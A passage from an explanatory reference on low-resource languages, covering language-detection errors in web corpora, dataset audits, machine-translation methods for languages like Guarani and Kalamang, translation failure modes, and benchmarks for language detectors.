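Caswell and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. One checked the words in each sentence, because the detector had looked only at letter sequences. The simplest filter kept a sentence if at least a fifth of its words were on a list of known words in the language. The median list had about 15,000 words. This filter removed the "essay" sentences, whose other words were not Oromo, but it cannot separate Nigerian Pidgin from English because so many English words are also Pidgin words.

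For such pairs they used a short list of distinctive words and kept any sentence that contained at least one. For example, *wetin* ("what") is common in Nigerian Pidgin and does not occur in English. To find these words automatically, they gave high scores to words that were frequent in the language's own text, rare in 7 million random web sentences, and absent from most other languages' text.

The other fix was to train a stronger detector, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It learned both to label languages and to reconstruct text from the web crawl, so its training included the noisy text it would later have to sort. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right language under each method.

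| | No filter | Known words | Distinctive words | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 2 | 86 | 76 | 95 |
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Chuvash | 5 | 3 | 22 | 5 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stronger model raised median precision from 5.5% to 71.2% according to the paper's summary, and from 6% to 60% according to its full table of seventeen languages. The model did best with small languages that have a large relative, such as Bhojpuri, which is related to Hindi. Word lists did little for these languages, but they easily caught English written in Cherokee letters, which the model let through. Nothing worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole. It resembles Portuguese, which is very common online, and Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole that was missing from the label set.

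Cleaning also removes a lot of text. Caswell and colleagues built a collection with the known-word filter and then passed it through the stronger model. For languages outside the hundred largest, the median collection shrank from 970,000 sentences to 100,000. Much of the removed text was rubbish, but they measured recall only on clean test sentences, so how much genuine web text was also removed is uncertain.

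### An audit of public collections

That crawl was internal to Google. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined collections that were already widely downloaded. Fifty-one volunteers checked samples from 205 language collections in five large public datasets. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain parallel text, while OSCAR and mC4 contain text in single languages. The volunteers checked 100 random lines from each collection, or every line if there were fewer, and marked each one as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all.

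Fewer than half the lines were correct in 87 of the 205 samples, including 44 of the 65 from CCAligned and 19 of the 20 from WikiMatrix. In 15 samples, no lines were correct. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The labels in a sixth dataset, JW300, were also checked, and 48 of 417 were for sign languages. The text under those labels was written English, Spanish or another large language, probably because the original web pages had sign-language videos embedded in them.

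Better language detection would not have caught every error. In about two-thirds of the sentence pairs sampled from WikiMatrix, both sentences were in the right language but had different meanings. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

These problems had gone unnoticed partly because averages are usually weighted by size. Weighted this way, 93% of the lines in mC4 were correct, because a few very large and very clean collections dominated. The figure fell to 72% when every language counted equally. Developers had also tested their datasets mainly on larger languages.

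The audit's percentages do not describe the datasets as a whole, because the volunteers chose the smallest collections and the languages they could read. One person judged each line, often without speaking the language. In a check on part of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers on whether a line was correct 79% of the time. A sample of a hundred lines would also contain no correct lines about one time in twenty, even if 3% of the collection were good. However, Kreutzer and colleagues told the volunteers to be forgiving, so the scores are probably too high.

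Filtering CCAligned again with a transformer detector raised median precision among the noisy collections from 14% to 44%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The share of correct sentences in the Lingala collection rose from 8% to 80%, but the collection shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to train on.

Kreutzer and colleagues were most worried about "representation washing", in which a dataset that advertises a hundred languages gives an impression of progress even if many of those languages have almost no usable text. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that Oromo is too hard for current methods if a model trained on an "Oromo" collection full of English does badly. Kreutzer and colleagues urged developers not to release collections with almost nothing in the right language.

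"Quality at a Glance" found some evidence that data quality affects translation. For 21 languages, it compared its audit scores with the translation quality of a model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Translation quality correlated at 0.66 with the size of a language's collection and at 0.44 with the share of correct lines. Multiplying size by that share estimates the number of good sentences, and this estimate correlated with translation quality at 0.73. With only 21 languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could be chance.

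### FineWeb2

Current collections use better detectors and add filters for individual languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built FineWeb2 from about 96 snapshots of the public web archive Common Crawl, and it covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. They judged that transformer detectors would be too slow and need too much computing power for so much text, so they used GlotLID. Its confidence scores are lower for some languages than for others, so they set a separate threshold for each, between 0.3 and 0.9.

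Researchers first collected an implausible 2 terabytes of supposed Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million speakers. Most of it was English and German. A filter that required at least two common Dagbani words should have removed this text, but the program had taken its list of common words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied many English articles for later translation, so the list included English words. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

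They then applied a version of the distinctive-word filter. For each of about 1,900 languages they listed words that occur at least 85% of the time in that language, and counted the documents that contained none of them. In roughly a third of the languages this was more than 10% of the documents, and only those languages got the filter. Native speakers labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages to check the result:

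| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2% | 27% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 2% | 4% | 89% |

The Bavarian collection became usable, but about 96% of the Moroccan Arabic collection was still not Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to poor examples of the language in the detector's training data. A word list built from the same data will share much of the detector's error.

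The filter was also too strict for some languages, such as Nigerian Pidgin, because few of their words are distinctive enough to be on the list. The researchers therefore kept rejected pages if the web address contained a clue such as "pidgin", "naija", "nigeria" or ".ng". This keeps real Pidgin pages, but it would also keep an English page from a Nigerian site if the detector had mislabelled it as Pidgin. The rule also keeps the BBC's pidgin pages, although they are in West African Pidgin English.

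The remaining text often comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of the 1,868 collections, more than half the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 203 collections have at least 10,000 documents.

### HPLT

HPLT, a European academic project, publishes a comparable collection for almost 200 languages. For its third release, described in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read random documents. For most of the languages, few or none of the documents were in the wrong language. The share in the wrong language was 4–11% for Yoruba, 19–31% for Asturian, where the wrong language was Spanish, and 66–75% for Bosnian (95% confidence intervals). The "Bosnian" was mostly Latin-script Serbian, which the detector could not label.

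Most of those 23 languages are large, so the low error rates elsewhere fit the formula's predictions but are weak evidence about the smallest collections. Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers, is a better guide to those. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) applied the method of Kreutzer and colleagues to every public Lombard collection they could find. Only 12% of the HPLT 3.0 sample was correct, and much of the rest was Romansh, Ladin or Piedmontese.

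The other scraped collections had different faults. Meta's No Language Left Behind data nominally contains 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but only 1 of the 100 checked was usable. If that sample is representative, Lombard has about 87,000 usable pairs there, which would move it from mid-resource to low-resource in Meta's newer categories. The CulturaX sample had no wrong-language text, but 93% of it was boilerplate, nearly all from Wikipedia stubs that bots had written about towns and public transport stops.

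One Eastern Lombard speaker made all these judgements, and another annotator might have judged differently. Signoroni and Rychlý rated 25% of their English–Lombard sample from WikiMatrix as usable, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues had found 12%. Either way, most of the collection is unusable. The usable text in nearly all the collections is also heavily skewed towards Western Lombard spelling, so Eastern speakers have less usable text than the totals suggest.

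Fedorova and colleagues describe "trash bin" languages, whose labels are wrongly given to noise and to text in languages the detector has no label for. In HPLT 3.0 the worst was Ligurian, another language of northern Italy. HPLT's developers have since switched to a new detector, OpenLID-v3, which adds a label for material that is not language. HPLT 4.0 also applies the agreement rule they had tested, keeping a document only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID give it the same label. This lowers the false positive rate, the term that matters most in the formula, but discards a substantial amount of text in low-resource languages.

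### Checking one language at a time

Filters built for a thousand languages can also miss the problems of a particular one. Slovak has about five million speakers and a larger close relative, Czech, but its FineWeb2 collection was not contaminated enough to qualify for the word-list filter. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent tools for searching the collection's 26.5 million documents and asked it to find systematic defects, without naming any. Each of the three runs cost less than $3. The agent turned its findings into simple rules, and a native speaker then labelled samples of the documents the rules caught, without knowing where each one came from.

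The rule for Czech labelled as Slovak matched 0.12% of the collection, and about half of the documents it caught were defective. A related rule for documents that mix Czech and Slovak matched 0.17%. These rules may miss other cases, and some short sentences are correct in both languages. *CHALIS* (2026), a set of hard test cases for detectors, gives the example *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"). Still, confusion with Czech seems to be a minor problem here, as expected for a language with millions of pages.

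The biggest defect was machine-generated spam on free web-hosting services, rather than text in the wrong language. These pages made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and they had passed the pipeline's language and quality filters. Machine-generated text also affects later systems that learn from it. The finished rules scan the whole collection in under a second, so speakers could rerun them on each new release. The agent was not essential to finding the defects. When the same model was given a well-chosen sample of 300 documents to read, it produced at least as many rules that held up, at less than half the cost.

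A developer can also raise x, the language's share of the pages, before running the detector. Suppose a crawler visits only websites where one page in 100 is in the language. With the same 99% recall and 0.01% false positive rate as in Caswell and colleagues' example, precision is then 99% instead of 0.1%. Kreutzer and colleagues credit this approach for the small amount of wrong-language text in ParaCrawl, whose developers picked websites by how much suitable text they contained. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that choosing web addresses can be more reliable than a detector for very low-resource languages such as Uyghur. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a set of South Slavic collections whose makers combine the two methods by running several detectors and then checking by hand the websites that supply the most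 text. However, ParaCrawl covered the fewest languages of the five datasets in the audit. Choosing websites requires someone who knows where the language's websites are, and a language that people write mainly in private chats may have hardly any.

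## How machine translation copes with little data, and how it fails

Even after the data is cleaned, a low-resource language usually has too little text to train a good translation system by ordinary methods, so developers look for ways to get more out of it. Guarani, an official language of Paraguay with several million speakers, is a typical example. *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (Dhawan, Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish-to-Guarani system trained on 26,032 sentence pairs, many of them from legal, health and educational texts. The Guarani half has about 400,000 words, roughly as many as four novels.

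### Learning from sentence pairs

Most neural translation systems have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which produces the translation from those numbers. Training on one Spanish–Guarani pair works as follows:

1. A tokenizer cuts the Spanish sentence into words and parts of words, and the program looks up a list of numbers for each piece.
2. The encoder adjusts each list according to the surrounding pieces, so *banco* ends up with different numbers in a sentence about money than in one about a park bench.
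3. The decoder produces the Guarani one piece at a time. At each step it gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder's numbers and the Guarani pieces so far.
4. The program looks up the probability *p* that the decoder gave to the piece the human translator used, and computes a penalty of −ln(*p*). A probability of 2% costs 3.9, and a probability of 50% costs 0.7. The program then changes the model's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

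Training repeats this many times over all the pairs. When translating new text, the decoder has no human translation to follow, so it continues from its own earlier output, and one early mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence.

Small collections make translation worse because the model needs examples of each word in its various forms. The Guarani for "house" is *óga*, but "my house" is *che róga* and "his or her house" is *hóga*. All three forms would appear many times in hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, but in 26,000 pairs many words appear once or never. Inconsistent spelling makes this worse, because the program treats two spellings of a word as two words. Dhawan and colleagues therefore rejoined letter combinations that stray spaces had split, such as "m b" for *mb*. They also dropped pairs in which one side had more than 2.5 times as many words as the other.

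### Sharing one model among many languages

Dhawan and colleagues started with mBART, which Meta had trained to repair damaged text in 50 languages. These included Spanish but not Guarani, so the Guarani pairs were needed mainly to teach the model Guarani. The resulting model scored 42.0 on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. The best systems in contests on the same language pair scored 33.6 in 2021 and 40.4 in 2023.

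Meta's NLLB-200, released in 2022, is a single model that translates between about 200 languages, including Guarani. A tag sets the output language, and all the languages share the same parameters. What the model learns from a language with plenty of training data can therefore improve its output in one with little, especially if the two are related.

A shared model also has a shared vocabulary, which usually favours large languages. When a tokenizer has few pieces for a language, it breaks words into tiny fragments that the model has to put back together. Alastruey and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, cut the average sentence across 212 languages into 81 pieces. Doubling the vocabulary to 256,000 pieces, with most of the additions for smaller languages, reduced this to 45. In a small test model, the change raised the average chrF++ for translation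 out of English from 17.8 to 22.5.

### Making artificial pairs

Back-translation uses text that exists in only one language. To improve Spanish-to-Guarani translation, a developer collects Guarani text, translates it into Spanish with an existing system and trains on the resulting pairs. The Spanish may be clumsy, but the model learns to produce Guarani from text that people wrote.

Dhawan and colleagues did the reverse. They used NLLB-200 to translate Spanish photo captions into Guarani and added about 27,000 of these pairs to the real ones, which raised the score from 42.0 to 44.0. This method, called forward translation, is convenient when a language has little untranslated text, but the model learns to imitate NLLB-200's Guarani, including its mistakes. The gain may also be overstated, because the scores come from the development sentences, which developers normally use to decide when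 to stop training. Aymara, with only 6,531 real pairs, gained four points, while Quechua, with 154,008, gained 0.7, though it also received far fewer artificial pairs.

Back-translation needs a starting system good enough to produce useful text. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written text. They trained NLLB-200 on about 1,200 sentence pairs, then added 400 more that were either translated by humans or had one side produced by machine.

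| Training data (chrF++) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 pairs | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| plus 400 back-translated pairs | 32.0 | 31.6 |
| plus 400 human pairs | 38.7 | 36.9 |

The artificial pairs improved translation into English, which NLLB-200 already produced well, but made translation into Kalamang worse. The human pairs improved translation in both directions, and by a larger amount.

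Alastruey and colleagues used back-translation on a much larger scale, starting from web text in more than 2,000 languages. They selected the text with the detector GlotLID, so any mislabelled pages that passed its confidence threshold became training material. Other programs then discarded translations that seemed too far in meaning from the original, repeated themselves, or merely copied the source. In a test model, the filtered pairs raised the average chrF++ for translation into the least-resourced group of languages from 20.0 to 24.3.

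Adding more artificial text eventually stopped helping. The score for translation from low-resource languages into English was highest (41.1) when a fifth of the training text was back-translated, and it fell to 39.9 when three-quarters was. Scores for high-resource languages kept rising.

### Continuing the training of a general language model

A general language model learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly from English and other large languages. Developers can continue this training with text in smaller languages, mixed with sentence pairs written out as instructions to translate. Even an untranslated Guarani news article helps, because the model learns Guarani by predicting the next word. Alastruey and colleagues put the name of the language before each document so the model learns to connect the name with the text.

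Continued training can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, so a further stage of training on examples of requests and good answers restores it. Alastruey and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates translations and is trained to favour those with higher automatic scores. This brought only small gains.

Developers can also help a finished model by searching a database for sentence pairs similar to the new text and putting them in the prompt. Alastruey and colleagues included up to 80 sentence pairs. Their model's average chrF++ rose from 39.8 to 42.1 for language pairs with at least 30,000 stored examples, but only from 31.0 to 31.6 for those with fewer.

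### Learning a language from one grammar book

More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, but far fewer have a large collection of translations. If a language model could learn from a grammar, thousands of languages might become translatable without new data. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues created a test of this idea, Machine Translation from One Book. They put a linguist's grammar of Kalamang into the prompts of language models and asked them to translate. The results suggested that a model could learn a language absent from its training data.

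Aycock and colleagues split the 500-page grammar book into about 18,000 words of Kalamang examples with English translations and 81,000 words of grammatical explanation. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested the model on 100 sentences.

| In the prompt (chrF++) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
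| Examples with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the examples. Translation into English was as good with the examples alone as with the explanations added. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the plain examples, but only 0.7 higher than examples that each had a gloss, a word-by-word analysis. The scores closely tracked how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. That probably also explains why the explanations were better than nothing, since they mention Kalamang words too. After an hour of training on the same examples, NLLB-200 matched Gemini with the whole book for translation into Kalamang but did worse into English.

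The researchers repeated the test with a grammar of Paraguayan Guarani, a language Gemini already had some knowledge of. Gemini scored 26.6 translating into Guarani without any help. The score fell to 22.2 with the whole grammar in the prompt, and to 19.3 with only the grammar's explanations. A short prompt with a few relevant example sentences for each word raised it to 29.2. The length of the book may have made its useful parts harder for the model to use.

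Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and a stronger one might use the explanations better. But *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) also found only small gains from grammar when translating Manchu, even though the program picked out just the passages relevant to each sentence. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports that other researchers found no improvement in translation from grammatical information, and worse results when they asked the model to reason through it step by step. Aycock and colleagues found that adding a standardised description of Kalamang's grammatical features to the example sentences helped Gemini a little with other tasks, such as telling a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one. For translation, they recommend that projects collect sentence pairs rather than write more grammatical description.

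### Meta's Omnilingual MT

Alastruey and colleagues combined most of these methods in Omnilingual MT, which Meta presented in March 2026. Bible translations in about 1,600 languages supply much of its parallel text and are the only source for many of those languages. The researchers added dictionary entries in about 1,000 languages, web pages and PDF documents in about 2,000, sentences from volunteers, the back-translated pairs, and translations commissioned for about 100 low-resource languages. They capped the web text at 50,000 documents per language so that large languages would not crowd out small ones.

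OMT-LLaMA is a further-trained version of Llama 3. Its largest version has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and it can translate into more than 1,000 languages. OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters and a separate encoder and decoder. It can translate from about 1,600 languages but into only about 250.

OMT-NLLB's encoder converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with the same meaning get similar lists in any language. The decoder can therefore train on untranslated text, for example by rebuilding a Guarani sentence from its list. Scores improved for 105 of the 114 languages trained with such text, and the average gain across the group was 5.2 points. In later stages of training, the decoder receives a list for each piece of the sentence instead of one for the whole, and the encoder and decoder train together on pairs of translated sentences.

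The researchers compared their models with others on BOUQuET, a new test set in 275 languages. The table shows average chrF++ scores for two of the resource categories that Meta defines by the amount of parallel text.

| | Low-resource into English | English into low-resource | Extremely low-resource into English | English into extremely low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA, 8 billion | 38.7 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
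| OMT-NLLB, 3 billion | 37.4 | 27.3 | 28.4 | 17.5 |
| NLLB-200, 3 billion | 32.1 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 33.3 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 27.5 | 13.1 | 21.6 | 9.5 |

Continued training more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's score for translation into low-resource languages, and it then outscored a model almost nine times its size. NLLB-200 still scored higher than the new models for translation from English into high-resource languages, and several general models scored slightly higher for translation into English from languages with fewer than 1,000 sentence pairs.

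### Translating from a language is easier than translating into it

The main finding of Omnilingual MT is that models can translate from many more languages than they can translate into. The researchers held the Gospel of John out of training and used it in 1,560 languages to estimate how many languages the models can handle in each direction.

For translation into English, they estimated the score that human raters would give on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that crucial information is missing or wrong. They called an average of 2.5 "passable", meaning that the main point of a sentence usually comes through, and an average of 3.5 "good".

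| | "Passable" into English | "Good" into English |
|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA | 440 languages | about 130 |
| OMT-NLLB | 416 languages | about 130 |
| NLLB-200 | 221 languages | about 130 |

The number of languages with passable machine translation roughly doubled, but the number with good translation did not change. Readers can now get the gist of texts translated from the added languages.

These figures are estimates based on translations of the Gospel. An automatic metric, not human raters, scored the translations, and the researchers converted its scores using a curve fitted to human ratings of other texts. The new models had trained on the rest of the Bible in most of the same languages, an advantage they would not have when translating a medical form or a chat message. The English Bible is also widely available online, so a model that recognises a few names may be able to complete a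 verse from memory.

The researchers found that, when translating out of English, the competing systems produced output more than marginally better than random for 300 to 400 languages, and OMT-LLaMA did so for about 1,200. Translations above that level may still be unusable, and the researchers acknowledge that no automatic metric can judge grammar or naturalness in these languages. They also did not adjust the instructions for each competing model, so some of them might do better with a clearer description of the target language.

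Human ratings on BOUQuET support the general picture, although they cover only 57 translation directions. OMT-LLaMA averaged 3.38 out of 5, against 2.67 for the strongest competitor. The difference was largest for translation from higher-resource into lower-resource languages, at 2.99 against 1.61. For Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script, Spanish into Tzotzil, and Purepecha into Spanish, both systems mostly received the lowest possible rating.

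A general model shows the same gap with Guarani. When Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini without any help in the prompt, it scored 41.3 from Guarani into English and 26.6 from English into Guarani. Scores in different output languages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect. A model translating from Guarani can work with the words it recognises and fill in the rest with plausible English, but to translate into Guarani it has to produce every word, ending and accent itself.

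*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) looked for the point inside a model where translation breaks down. The researchers decoded the partial results at each successive processing layer of two multilingual models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. In more than 90% of cases where the final answer was right, an earlier layer already had the right answer in a language other than the one requested. With Marathi and other languages that the models did not support well, the later layers lost correct intermediate answers without producing a correct translation.

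### How translations go wrong

Wrong-language output is a translation in a language other than the one requested, such as Russian when the user asked for Chinese. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) used a language detector to check the output of several systems. LlaMAX, an open model, failed to produce Turkish or Japanese for more than 99% of sentences. GemmaX2 failed more than 70% of the time for Japanese, Czech and Turkish, although it had the best score on an automatic estimate of translation quality. These are large languages with plenty of text, so the failures probably reflect both how these models follow instructions and how much data they had.

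Automatic metrics often miss output in the wrong language because many of them compare meaning without checking the language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns that COMET, a widely used metric, can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. Alastruey and colleagues found that every model they tested tended to answer in the wrong language, so they used a language detector to lower the scores of such output. If the detector has no label for the target language, it counts a correct translation as an error, and it may miss output in a closely related language.

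A hallucinated translation is fluent text whose content is not in the source. The decoder chooses a likely next word at every step, whether or not the encoder has given it useful information. If the source is unfamiliar, the decoder can produce a smooth sentence about something else or keep repeating a phrase. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes an analysis by Guerreiro and colleagues of more than a hundred language pairs, in which hallucinations occurred mainly with low-resource languages.

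It is hard to predict which sentences will cause hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) collected 2,178 English sentences that caused hallucinations when translated into Chinese. Only 5 to 19 of them also caused hallucinations in each of the other target languages, so developers cannot assume that a sentence that is safe in one language is safe in another.

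Copying leaves part or all of the source untranslated. In the Louisiana Creole example at the start of this reference, Google Translate returned "li marsh pa" unchanged at the end of an English sentence. Copying may partly come from training data, since web collections contain many supposed translations that are the same text twice.

A system may also borrow from a larger related language. In tests by Alastruey and colleagues, systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often produced text closer to Modern Standard Arabic. Human raters gave lower scores for this, but the automatic metrics did not. It can be hard to decide what counts as an error in Guarani, because many Paraguayans mix Spanish into their everyday Guarani. Mixed language and loan words were among the most common reasons Meta's raters disagreed.

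Fluent output hides most of these errors from the people who rely on it. People who need a translation from Guarani usually cannot check it against the original, and those who need one into Guarani cannot judge the result. In one of Alastruey and colleagues' examples, a system translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers into fluent English as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger". Under the rating guidelines, this translation should score 2 out of 5, but the automatic metrics penalised it less because the rest of the sentence was right.

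Machine translation can also fail on specialised text. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts checked three commercial language models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The translations were broadly reliable for his main claims, but passages with rare technical terms often contained critical errors that a reader without Greek could not see. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) documents language models making up words in Irish.

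Asking another model to check a translation's grammar offers limited protection. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, including Guarani, and more than 50 models were asked whether each was grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The models usually erred by accepting faulty sentences. The linguists had deliberately kept the sentences that models found hardest, so the models would do better on ordinary text.

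No single error rate describes these failures. The wrong-language figures above reach more than 99%, but they come from particular open models and would be misleading if applied to a strong commercial one. Studies also count errors differently. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) counts output as wrong-language only when a detector is more than 60% confident, so it misses short or ambiguous errors.

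### Google's move to Gemini and the newest models

Google Translate has offered Guarani since 2022. In December 2025 Google began using Gemini, its general language model, for text translation there. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, says the change improves the translation of idioms, slang and local expressions. The rollout began in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Yao names Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German among them. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* adds that Google planned to include more languages.

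The older system remains in use alongside the new one. 石井 (2026) reports in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that in September 2026 the Android app in Japan let users choose between an "advanced" Gemini model and a "classic" one. Speakers of languages that Gemini translation does not yet cover still depend on the older system.

Speech translation also covers fewer languages than the almost 250 that Google Translate accepts as text. The live translation feature that Google introduced with Gemini in December 2025 supports more than 70. In October 2026, Google's video-meeting service, Meet, added a feature that automatically detects and translates 63 languages (Steele, 2026, *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*).

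General models could still help smaller languages, because recent ones translate them much better than earlier systems did. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared OpenAI models with NLLB-200 on translations from English into 40 languages. GPT-5.2-chat won 94.8% of the comparisons on average. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which may favour text like its own, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large margin.

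*DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, scored translations with MetricX, an automatic metric on which lower scores are better and 25 is the worst. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best, scoring 2.4 on high-resource languages and 3.5 on low-resource ones. Two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, scored 17.6 and 14.8 on the low-resource languages. People who need to run a free model on their own computer may therefore get far worse translations than the best commercial services provide.

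Burkert and colleagues also tested translation by having each model translate English sentences into another language and back. Three language models then rated how much of the meaning had survived. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of the public web archive Common Crawl. English accounts for 41% of the archive, and Fijian and Dzongkha for about 0.0001% each. Low-resource languages did much worse, but the gap narrowed with successive model releases.

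The 30 languages in that test all have an accepted written standard. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish, for example, because it has two competing standards and two writing systems, and they considered Guarani a borderline case because of its dialects. The gap may therefore not be narrowing for languages without a settled spelling, which often have even less text to learn from.

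## How well the systems work, and how far the tests can be trusted

Scores for detection and translation come from test sets, which are collections of texts whose language or correct translation is already known. A fair test uses the kind of text people write, has answers that speakers of the language have checked, and contains nothing the program was trained on. Such tests are easy to build for English or French, but if a language's only long published text is a Bible translation, developers have to train and test on the same book.

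### Detectors on web text

*CommonLID*, published in January 2026, tests language detectors on ordinary web pages. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, read pages in languages they knew and highlighted the parts written in each one. After cleaning, the set has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. Only about an eighth of the lines had more than one reader, and on those the readers genuinely disagreed about 2.3% of the time, mostly over which kind of Arabic a line was in.

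The researchers ran eight detectors on these lines and on the professionally translated sentences of FLORES+. The table gives each detector's average F1, with every language counting equally, and the number of languages it covers in brackets.

| | FLORES+, all languages | FLORES+, covered languages | *CommonLID*, all languages | *CommonLID*, covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 94.2 | 96.5 (204) | 60.4 | 68.6 (96) |
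| CLD2 | 45.0 | 87.8 (105) | 49.5 | 79.3 (68) |
| fastText (Meta's 218-language version) | 80.3 | 92.2 (182) | 49.3 | 72.6 (74) |
| OpenLID | 83.5 | 90.4 (193) | 47.4 | 68.0 (76) |
| FUN-LangID | 68.8 | 86.2 (165) | 46.4 | 57.8 (86) |
| Franc | 61.9 | 80.4 (160) | 39.3 | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | 28.1 | 71.5 (78) | 34.3 | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID (African languages) | 15.9 | 67.9 (49) | 9.2 | 43.5 (23) |

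A detector's F1 is zero for any language it has no label for, and the "all languages" columns include those zeros. CLD2's average F1 is 79.3 on the 68 web-text languages it covers and 49.5 (79.3 × 68 ÷ 109) on all 109. The first average is more useful to someone who knows that CLD2 covers their language, and the second to someone choosing a detector for many languages.

The "covered" scores can't be used to rank the detectors, because each is an average over a different set of languages, and a detector with few labels may have left out the hardest ones. On text from six test sets in 76 languages that all the detectors except AfroLID cover, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 scored 84.7. CLD2 was 14 times as fast, which matters when there are billions of pages to sort.

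GlotLID scores 28 points lower on web text than on clean translations, and some of its errors are plainly due to the text. It mistook an English line listing the Champions League, Liverpool and Real Madrid for Banjar, a language of Borneo. Lines like this, made up almost entirely of names, are common on the web but rare in professional translations.

Part of the drop comes from the test itself. When volunteers gave a line two defensible labels, such as Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, the set contains the line twice, so any single answer is wrong at least once. Thirty-one of the 109 languages have fewer than 100 lines. Irish and Polish have one line each and Nigerian Pidgin has two, but each counts as much in the average as Uzbek, which has 43,189. Some of the volunteers' labels also look wrong. For example, a volunteer labelled a headline about religious freedom as Uzbek, and GlotLID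 labelled it as Uyghur. The paper lists this as an error, but the headline appears to be Uyghur in Latin letters.

The researchers admit a more serious flaw in how they chose the text, because they relied on existing detectors. Pages in small languages are so rare that volunteers could not have found them in a random sample of the web, so the researchers used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to pick candidate pages. They also added pages from an existing collection that another detector had sorted. Volunteers never saw pages that all these detectors missed, and some volunteers had hardly any documents to label. The test therefore probably overstates recall, especially for the languages that detectors handle worst. It may also favour GlotLID, OpenLID and fastText over the other five detectors.

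### Language models as detectors

The same researchers tested four OpenAI models on about 15,000 texts sampled from the six test sets. They gave the models no examples and did not tune the prompts.

| F1 | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |

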